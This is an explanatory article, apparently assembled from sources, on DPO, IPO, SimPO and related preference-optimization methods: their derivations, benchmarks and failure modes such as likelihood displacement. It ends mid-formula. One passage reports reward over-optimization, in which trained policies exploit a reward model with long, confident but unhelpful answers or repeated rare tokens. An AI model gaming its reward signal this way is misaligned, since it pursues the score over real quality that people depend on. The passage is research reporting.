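# DPO, SimPO and ORPO, and whether model-generated preferences can replace human labels

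## Preference labels, reward models and the training objective

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), SimPO and ORPO are methods for fine-tuning a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label marking which response is better. Researchers introduced DPO in 2023 and the other two in 2024 as simpler substitutes for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure used to train ChatGPT. The labels originally came from human annotators. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), most of the popular datasets for such methods now take their labels from a strong language model.

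### A language model as a distribution over responses

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To write a response it draws a token from that distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

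$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, |y| is the number of tokens in y, and π is the model. The model in training, viewed as the distribution π(y | x), is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 has probability 0.1, and its log-probability is −0.69 − 0.22 − 1.39 = −2.30. Each token's log-probability is zero or negative, so long responses tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones, whatever their quality.

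A model pretrained only on web text continues its prompt, which does not reliably produce an answer. In Lambert's example, such a model may follow a question about the capital of France with one about the capital of Germany. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this by adjusting the model's parameters to raise the log-probability of good responses that the developer has collected for a set of prompts. The loss excludes the prompt tokens so that the model learns to answer questions rather than predict them. The standard recipe at the time of ChatGPT used about 10,000 examples for SFT. Tülu 3, an open recipe that the institute Ai2 published in 2024, used about a million, most of them machine-written.

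Training a model to imitate demonstrations has limits. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that good demonstrations are expensive and that qualities such as tone or politeness do not reduce to a single correct response. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. A comparison also includes an example of what the model should avoid, which a demonstration lacks.

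### What a preference label records

Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on responses from many language models. The prompt asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions change and the latest sources were worth checking. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. The prompt, the two answers and the annotator's choice form a preference pair, in which GPT-4's answer is the chosen response and Flan-T5-XXL's is the rejected response.

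The label records only which answer the annotator preferred. Zuma had left office in 2018, so the annotator may have chosen the GPT-4 answer for its accuracy. But that answer is also longer and more cautious, and the label doesn't show which of these qualities mattered. A model trained on many such pairs could learn to favor any of them.

To get from labels to a training signal, one needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, or reward, r, and that the chance of the first response beating the second depends only on the difference between their scores:

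$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the first response has score 2 and the second has score 1, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so annotators should prefer the first response roughly 73 times in 100. A difference of 3 raises that to 95, and equal scores give an even split. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, because the probability depends only on the difference. Comparisons therefore can't determine the absolute level of the scores, and the derivation of DPO relies on this.

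The Bradley-Terry model simplifies preferences by placing all responses to a prompt on one scale, so if annotators preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores could reproduce their choices. It also cannot distinguish disagreement between annotators from random variation in each annotator's choices. If seven people in ten prefer a short answer and three prefer a long one, the best-fitting score difference is log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. The difference would be the same if each of the ten picked the short answer 70% of the time.

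### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the classical three-step procedure. The first step is supervised fine-tuning, as described above.

Next comes the reward model. The fine-tuned model writes pairs of responses, people label them, and the developer trains a separate network to give each response a score that agrees with the labels. This network is usually a copy of the fine-tuned model with an added layer that produces one number per response. Writing y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one, the loss on each pair is the negative log of the probability that Bradley-Terry gives to the observed label:

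$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

If the reward model scores the chosen response one point above the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the chosen response one point below, the loss is 1.31, and training raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT followed, used 33,000 prompts for this step. Reinforcement learning needs a great many scores, and the trained reward model can provide them for responses that no person has read.

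In the last step the policy writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), shifts probability towards responses that score well. Ordinary gradient descent on the score does not work here, because drawing a token is a discrete choice through which one cannot differentiate. The quantity that the algorithm maximises is the reward minus a penalty:

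$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it. To calculate the divergence, we take responses drawn from the policy and average their log-probability under the policy minus their log-probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows quickly when the policy favours responses that are very unlikely under the reference model.

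The algorithm subtracts the penalty from the reward. For example, a response might have a reward model score of 2 and a log-probability of −20 under the policy and −25 under the reference model, a difference of 5. With β set to 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the algorithm uses a reward of 1.5. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's responses close to those the reward model was trained on, because the reward model's scores become less reliable further from them. It also preserves variety, since a policy that maximised reward alone could end up giving a single high-scoring answer to each prompt.

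If the constraint is too weak, Lambert writes, the result is over-optimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the actual quality of the responses peaks and then declines. Some policies have learned to write long, confident answers that were no more useful, and others have repeated rare tokens that the reward model happened to score highly. Researchers at Anthropic measured the effect in 2022 by splitting a preference dataset in half, fitting one reward model to each half, and training a policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other. Their test probably understates the problem, because any mistake that the annotators made consistently would appear in both halves. The KL term slows over-optimization but does not prevent it, and Lambert considers the problem unavoidable as long as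 the reward is a learned approximation.

RLHF therefore takes a lot of memory and computation. The developer has to keep the policy, the reference model and the reward model in memory, usually along with a network that PPO uses to estimate expected reward, and has to generate new text throughout training. DPO removes the reward model by training the policy directly on the preference pairs, and SimPO and ORPO remove the reference model as well.

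### Offline and online training

PPO trains online, on responses that the current policy generates. DPO in its original form trains offline, on a set of pairs that the developer fixed in advance. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) counts it as an advantage of DPO that the method does not depend on how the responses were generated, so a developer can train on pairs that another model wrote. The drawback is that the pairs stay fixed while the policy changes, so the labels may eventually concern text that the policy would hardly ever produce.

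Online DPO addresses this, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes its training loop. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. The policy then takes a training step on the ordinary DPO loss before writing new responses. Online DPO therefore brings back the reward model that DPO had removed, but uses it to label preferences. A person could in principle label them instead, but *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that consulting any judge, human or model, inside the training loop is expensive.

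That study therefore uses an arrangement that takes less compute. The model generates one batch of responses before training starts, and the developer then trains it offline on the labelled batch. Although the training is offline, the data are on-policy, meaning they come from the model being trained or a recent version of it.

The evidence mostly favours fresh data, though not by a wide margin. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) cites several studies in which online training often gave better results, and Lambert's review of comparisons between DPO and reinforcement learning puts DPO only slightly behind. However, *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points to work in which relying too heavily on on-policy data made training unstable and reduced performance.

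### How the benchmarks score a model

Much of the published evidence on these methods comes from three benchmarks, and *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) uses all three. Each benchmark replaces the human evaluator with a judge, a language model prompted to compare or grade responses.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Opponent | Usual judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 instructions | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate, raw or length-controlled |
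| Arena-Hard | 500 difficult, mostly technical queries | GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate |
| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn questions | None | GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo | Average grade from 1 to 10 |

On AlpacaEval 2 the judge compares the model's response with an opponent's and gives a probability that the model's is better. The win rate is the average of those probabilities, so a model that matches the opponent scores 50%. The judge is known to favour longer responses. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) instructed GPT-4 Turbo to be either concise or detailed, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. They corrected for length with a regression that predicts the judge's preference from the identity of the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero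 estimates what the win rate would have been had both responses been equally long. The same instructions moved this length-controlled win rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the gain fell just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.07). *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the correction requires both long and short responses from each model, and that AlpacaEval does not check that it has them.

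Arena-Hard draws its prompts from Chatbot Arena. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, had a language model rate 200,000 user queries for qualities such as specificity and complexity, and sampled from the topics that rated highest. A judge model writes its own answer first and then marks its preference on a five-point scale. It judges each prompt twice, with the order of the responses swapped, and a Bradley-Terry fit converts the resulting 1,000 judgments per model into a win rate. Harder prompts separate models better. Among 20 leading models of early 2024, Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of the pairs with confidence, compared with 22.6% for MT-Bench.

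MT-Bench is the oldest and coarsest of these tests. Its judge grades each response alone on a ten-point scale, which easily hides small differences between good models. But it supplied the main early evidence for using a model as a judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. However, when GPT-4 compared two very similar answers in both orders, it gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases. On ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 when given a reference solution.

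As of 2026, these tests are dated. Lambert places them in an early phase when developers evaluated little besides chat, before attention turned to reasoning and tool use. Their scores are still useful for comparing two training methods applied to the same starting model, but they are weak evidence of whether the responses are correct, and they measure human preference only indirectly.

### Removing a model and removing the annotator

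A developer can change the training algorithm by removing the reward model or the reference model, and can independently change the source of the preference labels by removing the human annotator. Descriptions of DPO, SimPO and ORPO often conflate these two changes.

DPO, as Rafailov and colleagues outline it, has no reward model, but people still label every pair of responses. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) kept the reward model and reinforcement learning but replaced human labels for harmlessness with AI feedback, which is labels from a language model following written principles.

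SimPO's best-known experiments combine the two changes. The loss contains neither a reward model nor a reference model, but a reward model labeled the training pairs for the instruction-tuned models. Meng and colleagues had the starting model write five responses to each prompt and scored them with PairRM, an existing reward model. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one.

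## How DPO turns preference labels into a loss

PPO maximizes reward minus a KL penalty by trial and error, but this objective also has an exact solution. Earlier researchers had derived a formula that gives the optimal policy for a known reward. Rafailov and colleagues inverted it to get the reward for which a given policy is optimal. They then fitted that reward to the preference labels, which trains the policy directly.

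### The best policy for a known reward

For a single prompt x, the quantity to maximise is the average of r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over responses drawn from the policy. Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation, and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

$$\min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

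The expression resembles a KL divergence, except that the values in the denominator do not sum to 1 and so do not form a probability distribution. Dividing them by their sum, Z(x), produces a proper distribution π*:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimise is then KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The sum Z(x), called the partition function, depends on the prompt, the reward and the reference model but not on π. The policy therefore affects only the KL term, which reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes π* as the reference policy "tilted by exponentiated reward".

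Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses and that β is 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × e^reward | Optimal probability | Log of optimal ÷ reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.784 | 0.450 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.173 | −0.550 |
| C | 0.2 | −1 | 0.074 | 0.042 | −1.550 |

The products sum to Z = 1.733, and dividing each by 1.733 gives the optimal probabilities. This policy has an expected reward of 0.742 and a KL divergence of 0.192, so it scores 0.550 on the objective. The reference policy would score 0.3. Always answering A would get the full reward of 1 but have a KL penalty of 0.693, for a total of 0.307.

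Nobody can calculate Z(x) for a real language model, because the sum covers every possible response. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 different responses of 100 tokens. Even estimating the sum takes a lot of computation, which is why the formula had been hard to use in practice.

### Solving for the reward

Taking the logarithm of the formula for π* and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

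$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the example, log Z is 0.550, and adding it to the log-ratios in the last column recovers the rewards 1, 0 and −1. For a real model, Z(x) is still unknown, so the equation can't give the reward of any single response. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so their rewards contain the same β log Z(x), which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. In the example, the log-ratios of A and B differ by 0.450 − (−0.550) = 1, which is also the difference between their rewards.

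Substituting this difference into the Bradley-Terry model expresses the probability of a human preference through the policy and the reference model alone. The DPO loss on a pair is the negative log of that probability, with the policy in training, π, in place of π*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

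This is the loss for training a reward model, with β times the log-ratio in place of the reward model's score. Rafailov and colleagues call that quantity the implicit reward, and the subtitle of their paper, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, refers to it. The loss contains no separate KL penalty. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the KL constraint enters only implicitly, through the reference model.

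Other researchers were developing losses that don't use reinforcement learning at about the same time. One such loss, SLiC-HF, penalises the policy until the log-probability of the chosen response exceeds that of the rejected one by a fixed margin. It also adds a supervised fine-tuning term and uses no reference model.

### What a training step does

Calculating the loss for a pair requires four log-probabilities, one from each model for each response. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −42 and the rejected one −35, and that partway through training the policy gives them −40 and −36. The log-ratios are +2 and −1, a difference of 3. With β at 0.1, the implicit rewards differ by 0.3 and the loss is 0.55. The policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability, but it has shifted towards the chosen response relative to the reference model, and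 the loss depends only on that shift.

Writing r̂ for the implicit reward, the gradient of the loss with respect to the policy's parameters is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta \, \sigma\big(\hat r(x, y_r) - \hat r(x, y_c)\big) \, \big[\nabla \log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_r \mid x)\big]$$

A step against this gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The sigmoid in front is a weight equal to the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the wrong ordering. At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. The pair above has a weight of 0.43. The weight would be 0.05 if the chosen response's implicit reward were 3 points higher than the rejected one's, and it would be 0.95 if it were 3 points lower. Training therefore concentrates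 on the pairs that the implicit reward still puts in the wrong order.

The reference model is frozen, so its probabilities drop out of the gradient's bracket and affect the update only through the weight. Removing the weight gives an older method called unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with nothing to slow either change. Rafailov and colleagues tried this on summaries of Reddit posts and got responses that repeated the word "when" dozens of times, which they attribute to the unconstrained lowering of probabilities.

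### How β controls the distance from the reference model

In the three-response example, halving β to 0.5 raises the optimal probability of A from 0.784 to 0.919, and a β of 5 lowers it to 0.568, close to the reference model's 0.5. The same trade-off appears in the loss. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, give the ratio that an ideal DPO policy reaches when a proportion p of annotators prefer the chosen response:

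$$\frac{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the chosen response is preferred 73% of the time, the odds p/(1 − p) are about 2.7. With β at 1, the policy multiplies the reference model's ratio of chosen to rejected probability by 2.7. With β at 0.5 it multiplies the ratio by 7.3, and with β at 0.1, the usual default, by about 21,000. The ratio compares whole responses, so even the largest of these changes can be small per token. A policy could produce it by raising the probability of each token in a 100-token chosen response by about 10%.

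When annotators split evenly, the odds are 1 and the ideal policy keeps the reference model's ratio. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of this by adding near-ties to the training data of a 7-billion-parameter translation model. The model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, which were scored with an automatic metric. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a near-tie. When near-ties made up half the data, the policies stayed closer to the reference model but translated worse at almost every level of KL divergence. Developers tend to leave such pairs out. The Llama 3 team discarded pairs of similar responses, and the Qwen2 team paired only the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest.

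### The training procedure

In Rafailov and colleagues' procedure, the developer collects preference pairs as they would for a reward model. The supervised fine-tuned model that wrote the responses serves as both the frozen reference and the starting point for the policy. The developer then trains the policy offline on the DPO loss with ordinary gradient descent. The reference model's log-probabilities never change, so the developer can calculate them once, before training. The original experiments used batches of 64 pairs, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a β of 0.1, or 0.5 for summarisation.

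Most developers would rather reuse a public dataset than collect labels, and the responses in it then come from someone else's model. If that model is available, Rafailov and colleagues use it as the reference. Otherwise, they fine-tune another language model on the dataset's chosen responses and use that. Fine-tuning makes the reference model more likely to produce text like the dataset's, which reduces the mismatch with the unavailable model that wrote the responses.

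### The equivalence theorem and its assumptions

The DPO loss can represent a reward only as β times a log-ratio, but Rafailov and colleagues show that this does not restrict the preferences it can express. They call two reward functions equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences, since Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two responses' rewards, and they lead to the same optimal policy. They prove that, if β is positive and the reference model gives every response a non-zero probability, each family of equivalent rewards contains exactly one that has the DPO form.

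Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward in the family gives the equivalent reward that DPO can represent. In the three-response example, this changes the rewards 1, 0 and −1 to 0.450, −0.550 and −1.550. Exactly minimising the DPO loss therefore gives the same policy as fitting a reward model to the same labels and then exactly solving the KL-constrained problem.

The original argument assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar et al., 2024) shows that the two procedures still produce the same policy when preferences don't follow the model, as long as some finite reward fits the labels best. That policy will be flawed if Bradley-Terry describes the annotators badly.

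A more demanding assumption is that the policy can represent any distribution over responses. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, note that a language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so changing the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of others. The model may therefore be unable to express the policy that corresponds to the reward that explains the labels. DPO then finds the closest available fit, and which fit is closest depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data.

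They construct a small case in which this goes wrong. The policy starts by giving equal probabilities to three responses, with rewards 3, 2 and 1. It has a single parameter θ, and the probabilities of the best, middle and worst responses are proportional to e^−θ, e^θ and 1, so raising the middle response's probability always lowers the best one's. Most of the comparisons in the dataset are between the middle and worst responses. Annotators usually prefer the middle one, and DPO raises θ to fit those labels. At θ = 0.5, the probability of the best response has fallen from 0.33 to 0.19 and the expected reward from 2 to 1.88. Reinforcement learning with an accurate reward model would have lowered θ. DPO would also have lowered it if most of the comparisons had been between the best and middle responses.

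The analysis assumes unlimited labels and perfect optimisation, so the failure does not come from noise or a shortage of data. But a policy with one parameter is much more rigid than a language model with billions, and the example doesn't show how often the failure occurs in real training.

### Near-deterministic preferences and IPO

Azar et al. (2023) raise a different objection, that the KL penalty restrains the policy less as the labels become more one-sided. If every annotator prefers one response to another, the Bradley-Terry model can produce a probability of 1 only if the difference in reward is infinite. The optimal policy then gives the rejected response a probability of zero, whatever the value of β.

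People rarely all prefer the same response, but a small group of labelers often agrees unanimously. If 80% of people would prefer one response and three people chosen at random label the pair, all three will choose that response about half the time. With one label per pair, every pair looks unanimous. The DPO loss on such a pair keeps falling as the policy widens the gap between the two responses, without ever reaching a minimum.

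RLHF has the same problem in principle, since the best-fitting reward would also be infinite. Azar and colleagues argue that this doesn't happen in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which therefore underfits the labels and produces moderate scores. The KL penalty can then hold the policy near the reference model. DPO loses this protection by removing the reward model.

Their remedy starts from a more general objective, in which the policy maximises some function of the probability that its response would beat another, minus the usual KL penalty. If Bradley-Terry holds, RLHF and DPO correspond to using the log-odds of that probability as the function. Log-odds have no upper limit. Going from a 99% to a 99.9% chance of winning adds 2.3, slightly more than going from 50% to 90%. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) uses the probability itself, which cannot exceed 1.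 *Explicit Preference Optimization* describes this as the ordinary RLHF objective with a different reward, namely the chance that a response beats one drawn from the reference model. A derivation like DPO's leads to the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(\log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

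The IPO loss is smallest when the two log-ratios differ by 1/(2β), which is 5 when β is 0.1, and it rises again if the gap widens. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and every label prefers the same one, DPO drives the probability of the preferred response to 1 for every β. Under IPO, that probability ends at 0.51 when β is 10, 0.62 when β is 1 and 0.99 when β is 0.1, so β again determines how far the policy moves.

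Azar and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with three possible responses. Each pair was labelled once, and the labels followed a single ranking. During 18,000 training steps, DPO converged on the top response at every β they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when β was large. These simulations had no prompts and no language model, so they support the mathematics but don't show how badly a real model overfits.

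IPO has its own weaknesses. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes that it sets the same target for every pair, which strengthens the training signal on nearly tied pairs and weakens it on pairs with a large difference in quality. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that, because the target is relative to the reference model, the loss can reach zero while the policy still ranks the pair wrongly. In the earlier example, the reference model's log-probability was 7 lower for the chosen response than for the rejected one. IPO with β at 0.1 would stop when the gap had shrunk to 2, with the rejected response still more probable. According to *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), both DPO and IPO control only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities and do not keep either probability close to its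 reference value.

Few studies directly compare DPO and IPO on language models. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 31.7% after IPO. When they trained on pairs made from MMLU-Pro's own questions, accuracy was similar for the two methods, at 46.6% for DPO and 47.2% for IPO. Their variant of DPO, which adds trainable terms to correct for the limits of the policy, did better than both. IPO remains in use, and *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) bases one of its training algorithms on it, citing the same concern about unbounded implicit rewards.

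### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO in 2023 on models of up to 6 billion parameters. People supplied the preference labels for summarisation and dialogue, and a classifier supplied them for the sentiment task.

| Task | Model | Training labels | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | GPT-2-large | Sentiment classifier | Classifier's score at a given KL divergence | DPO above PPO throughout |
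| Reddit summaries | GPT-J (6B) | Human | Win rate against human-written summaries, judged by GPT-4 | DPO about 61%, PPO 57% |
| Reddit summaries | GPT-J (6B) | Human | DPO against PPO, judged by people | DPO preferred 58% of the time |
| News summaries | The Reddit policies | No further training | Win rate against the dataset's summaries, judged by GPT-4 | DPO 36%, PPO 26% |
| Dialogue | Pythia-2.8B | Human | Win rate against the dataset's chosen responses, judged by GPT-4 | DPO similar to or better than best of 128 |

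The sentiment task was the only one in which the researchers knew the true reward, which was a classifier's score for how positive a text was. GPT-2-large wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 film review openings, and the classifier ranked them, which gave six preference pairs per opening and 150,000 in total. The researchers then did 22 training runs, using several methods and varying how strongly each held the policy to the reference model. Every 100 steps they measured the policy's average reward and its KL divergence from the reference model. DPO obtained the highest reward at every level of divergence. It even outperformed a version of PPO that had direct access to the classifier's scores, which suggests that DPO's advantage came from better optimisation and not from a better estimate of the reward.

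These labels were deterministic because they always favoured the continuation that the classifier scored as more positive. Azar and colleagues expect DPO to ignore the reference model when labels are deterministic, yet here it achieved high reward with low divergence from that model. The result is compatible with their prediction, which concerns the end point of training, because the measurements include policies from early in each run. Azar and colleagues accept that stopping early can limit overfitting.

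For the Reddit summaries, DPO and PPO started from the same fine-tuned model. The human labels came from an existing dataset, whose summaries came from a different but similarly trained model. Both methods achieved their reported win rates at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks its most probable next token. At higher temperatures, where the choice is more random, PPO's win rate fell as low as that of the untrained GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. The researchers had barely tuned β, so DPO might have done better still.

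Twenty-five volunteers, mostly computer science students and recent graduates from Stanford, also compared summaries. They preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of 272 judgments, which gives a margin of error of about six percentage points. The true margin of error is probably somewhat wider, because two people judged each pair of summaries. GPT-4, which agreed with the volunteers about as often as they agreed with one another, preferred DPO's summaries 54% of the time. DPO's lead in this comparison is therefore modest, if it exists at all.

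The researchers also tested the policies on unfamiliar text by having them summarise CNN and Daily Mail articles without further training. DPO kept its lead over PPO, although both lost most comparisons with the dataset's summaries. Unlike DPO, PPO had been trained on additional unlabelled Reddit posts, so the result was early evidence that DPO could generalise from the labelled pairs alone.

The dialogue experiment used 170,000 conversations from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. No suitable fine-tuned model existed, so the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B on the chosen responses to create a reference model. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose responses beat the chosen ones in the test set. It also matched or exceeded a "best of 128" baseline, in which the reference model writes 128 responses and a reward model picks the best.

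This experiment lacked a competent PPO model for comparison. The researchers tried a publicly available one but found no setting at which it outperformed the base Pythia model, so they used best-of-128 sampling as a rough substitute for PPO. Their evidence that DPO beats PPO therefore comes only from the sentiment and summarisation experiments. In the later comparisons that Lambert reviews, DPO performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning.

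## What DPO does to response probabilities, and where it fails

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall while both responses become less probable. Suppose training lowers the chosen response's log-probability by 5 and the rejected one's by 25. With β at 0.1, the difference between the implicit rewards is 0.1 × (−5 + 25) = 2, and the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.127. The chosen response is now about 148 times less likely than under the reference model. The loss would be the same if the chosen response had gained 10 and the rejected one had lost 10.

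The probabilities of all possible responses sum to 1, so if the chosen and rejected responses both become less likely, other responses must become more likely. The DPO loss for the pair has no term for those other responses, which may be better or worse than the chosen one.

### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, coined the term "likelihood displacement" for when the probability of chosen responses falls even as the loss falls. They call it benign when the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse, for example because they mean the opposite. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) plots a training run in which the chosen response's log-probability rises slowly and then declines, while the rejected one's falls throughout. *ACPO* (2026) found the same pattern in models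 trained on images and text.

Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, on large numbers of training examples or tokens, or on the initial supervised fine-tuning. Razin and colleagues therefore tested the simplest case they could. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model said in one word whether it agreed. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred words, then ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt, and repeated this with up to ten different prompts.

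| Model | Preference | Largest fall in the chosen word's probability | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes, and other spellings of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah, and other spellings of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, and other spellings of "sure" |

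Displacement also occurred in models trained without the fine-tuning, and with the IPO loss. Under IPO, OLMo's probability of "No" fell from 0.88 to 0.01.

The table gives the largest fall between any two steps, and some of the harmful shifts did not last. In the OLMo runs trained to prefer No to Never, the probability of Yes had risen by an average of 0.40 after five steps, but by step 25 most of the probability had moved to "no" with a leading space, which is a separate token. In the Llama runs trained to prefer Sure to Yes, the probability of Sure was on average 0.86 higher after 100 steps than at the start.

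### Why chosen responses lose probability

A language model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of the token's vector and the hidden embedding, a vector that represents the text so far. A DPO step moves the hidden embedding, which changes every token's score at once. The embedding moves in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, so any other token whose vector points that way gets a higher score. As a result, a DPO step on one-word responses doesn't always raise the chosen word's probability, though it would if training could adjust each token's score separately.

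As a simplified example, suppose the vectors place Never, No and Yes at −2, −1 and +1 on a scale of how affirmative they are, and training moves the hidden embedding only along this scale. Training the model to prefer No to Never moves the embedding by −1 − (−2) = +1, which changes the scores by −2 for Never, −1 for No and +1 for Yes. If No started with a probability of 0.85, Yes with 0.10 and Never with 0.05, they end at 0.53, 0.46 and 0.01. The loss falls because Never's score drops more than No's, but the probability that both lose goes to Yes.

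For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of how similar the two responses look to the model, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Writing h for the hidden embedding at each token position, it is

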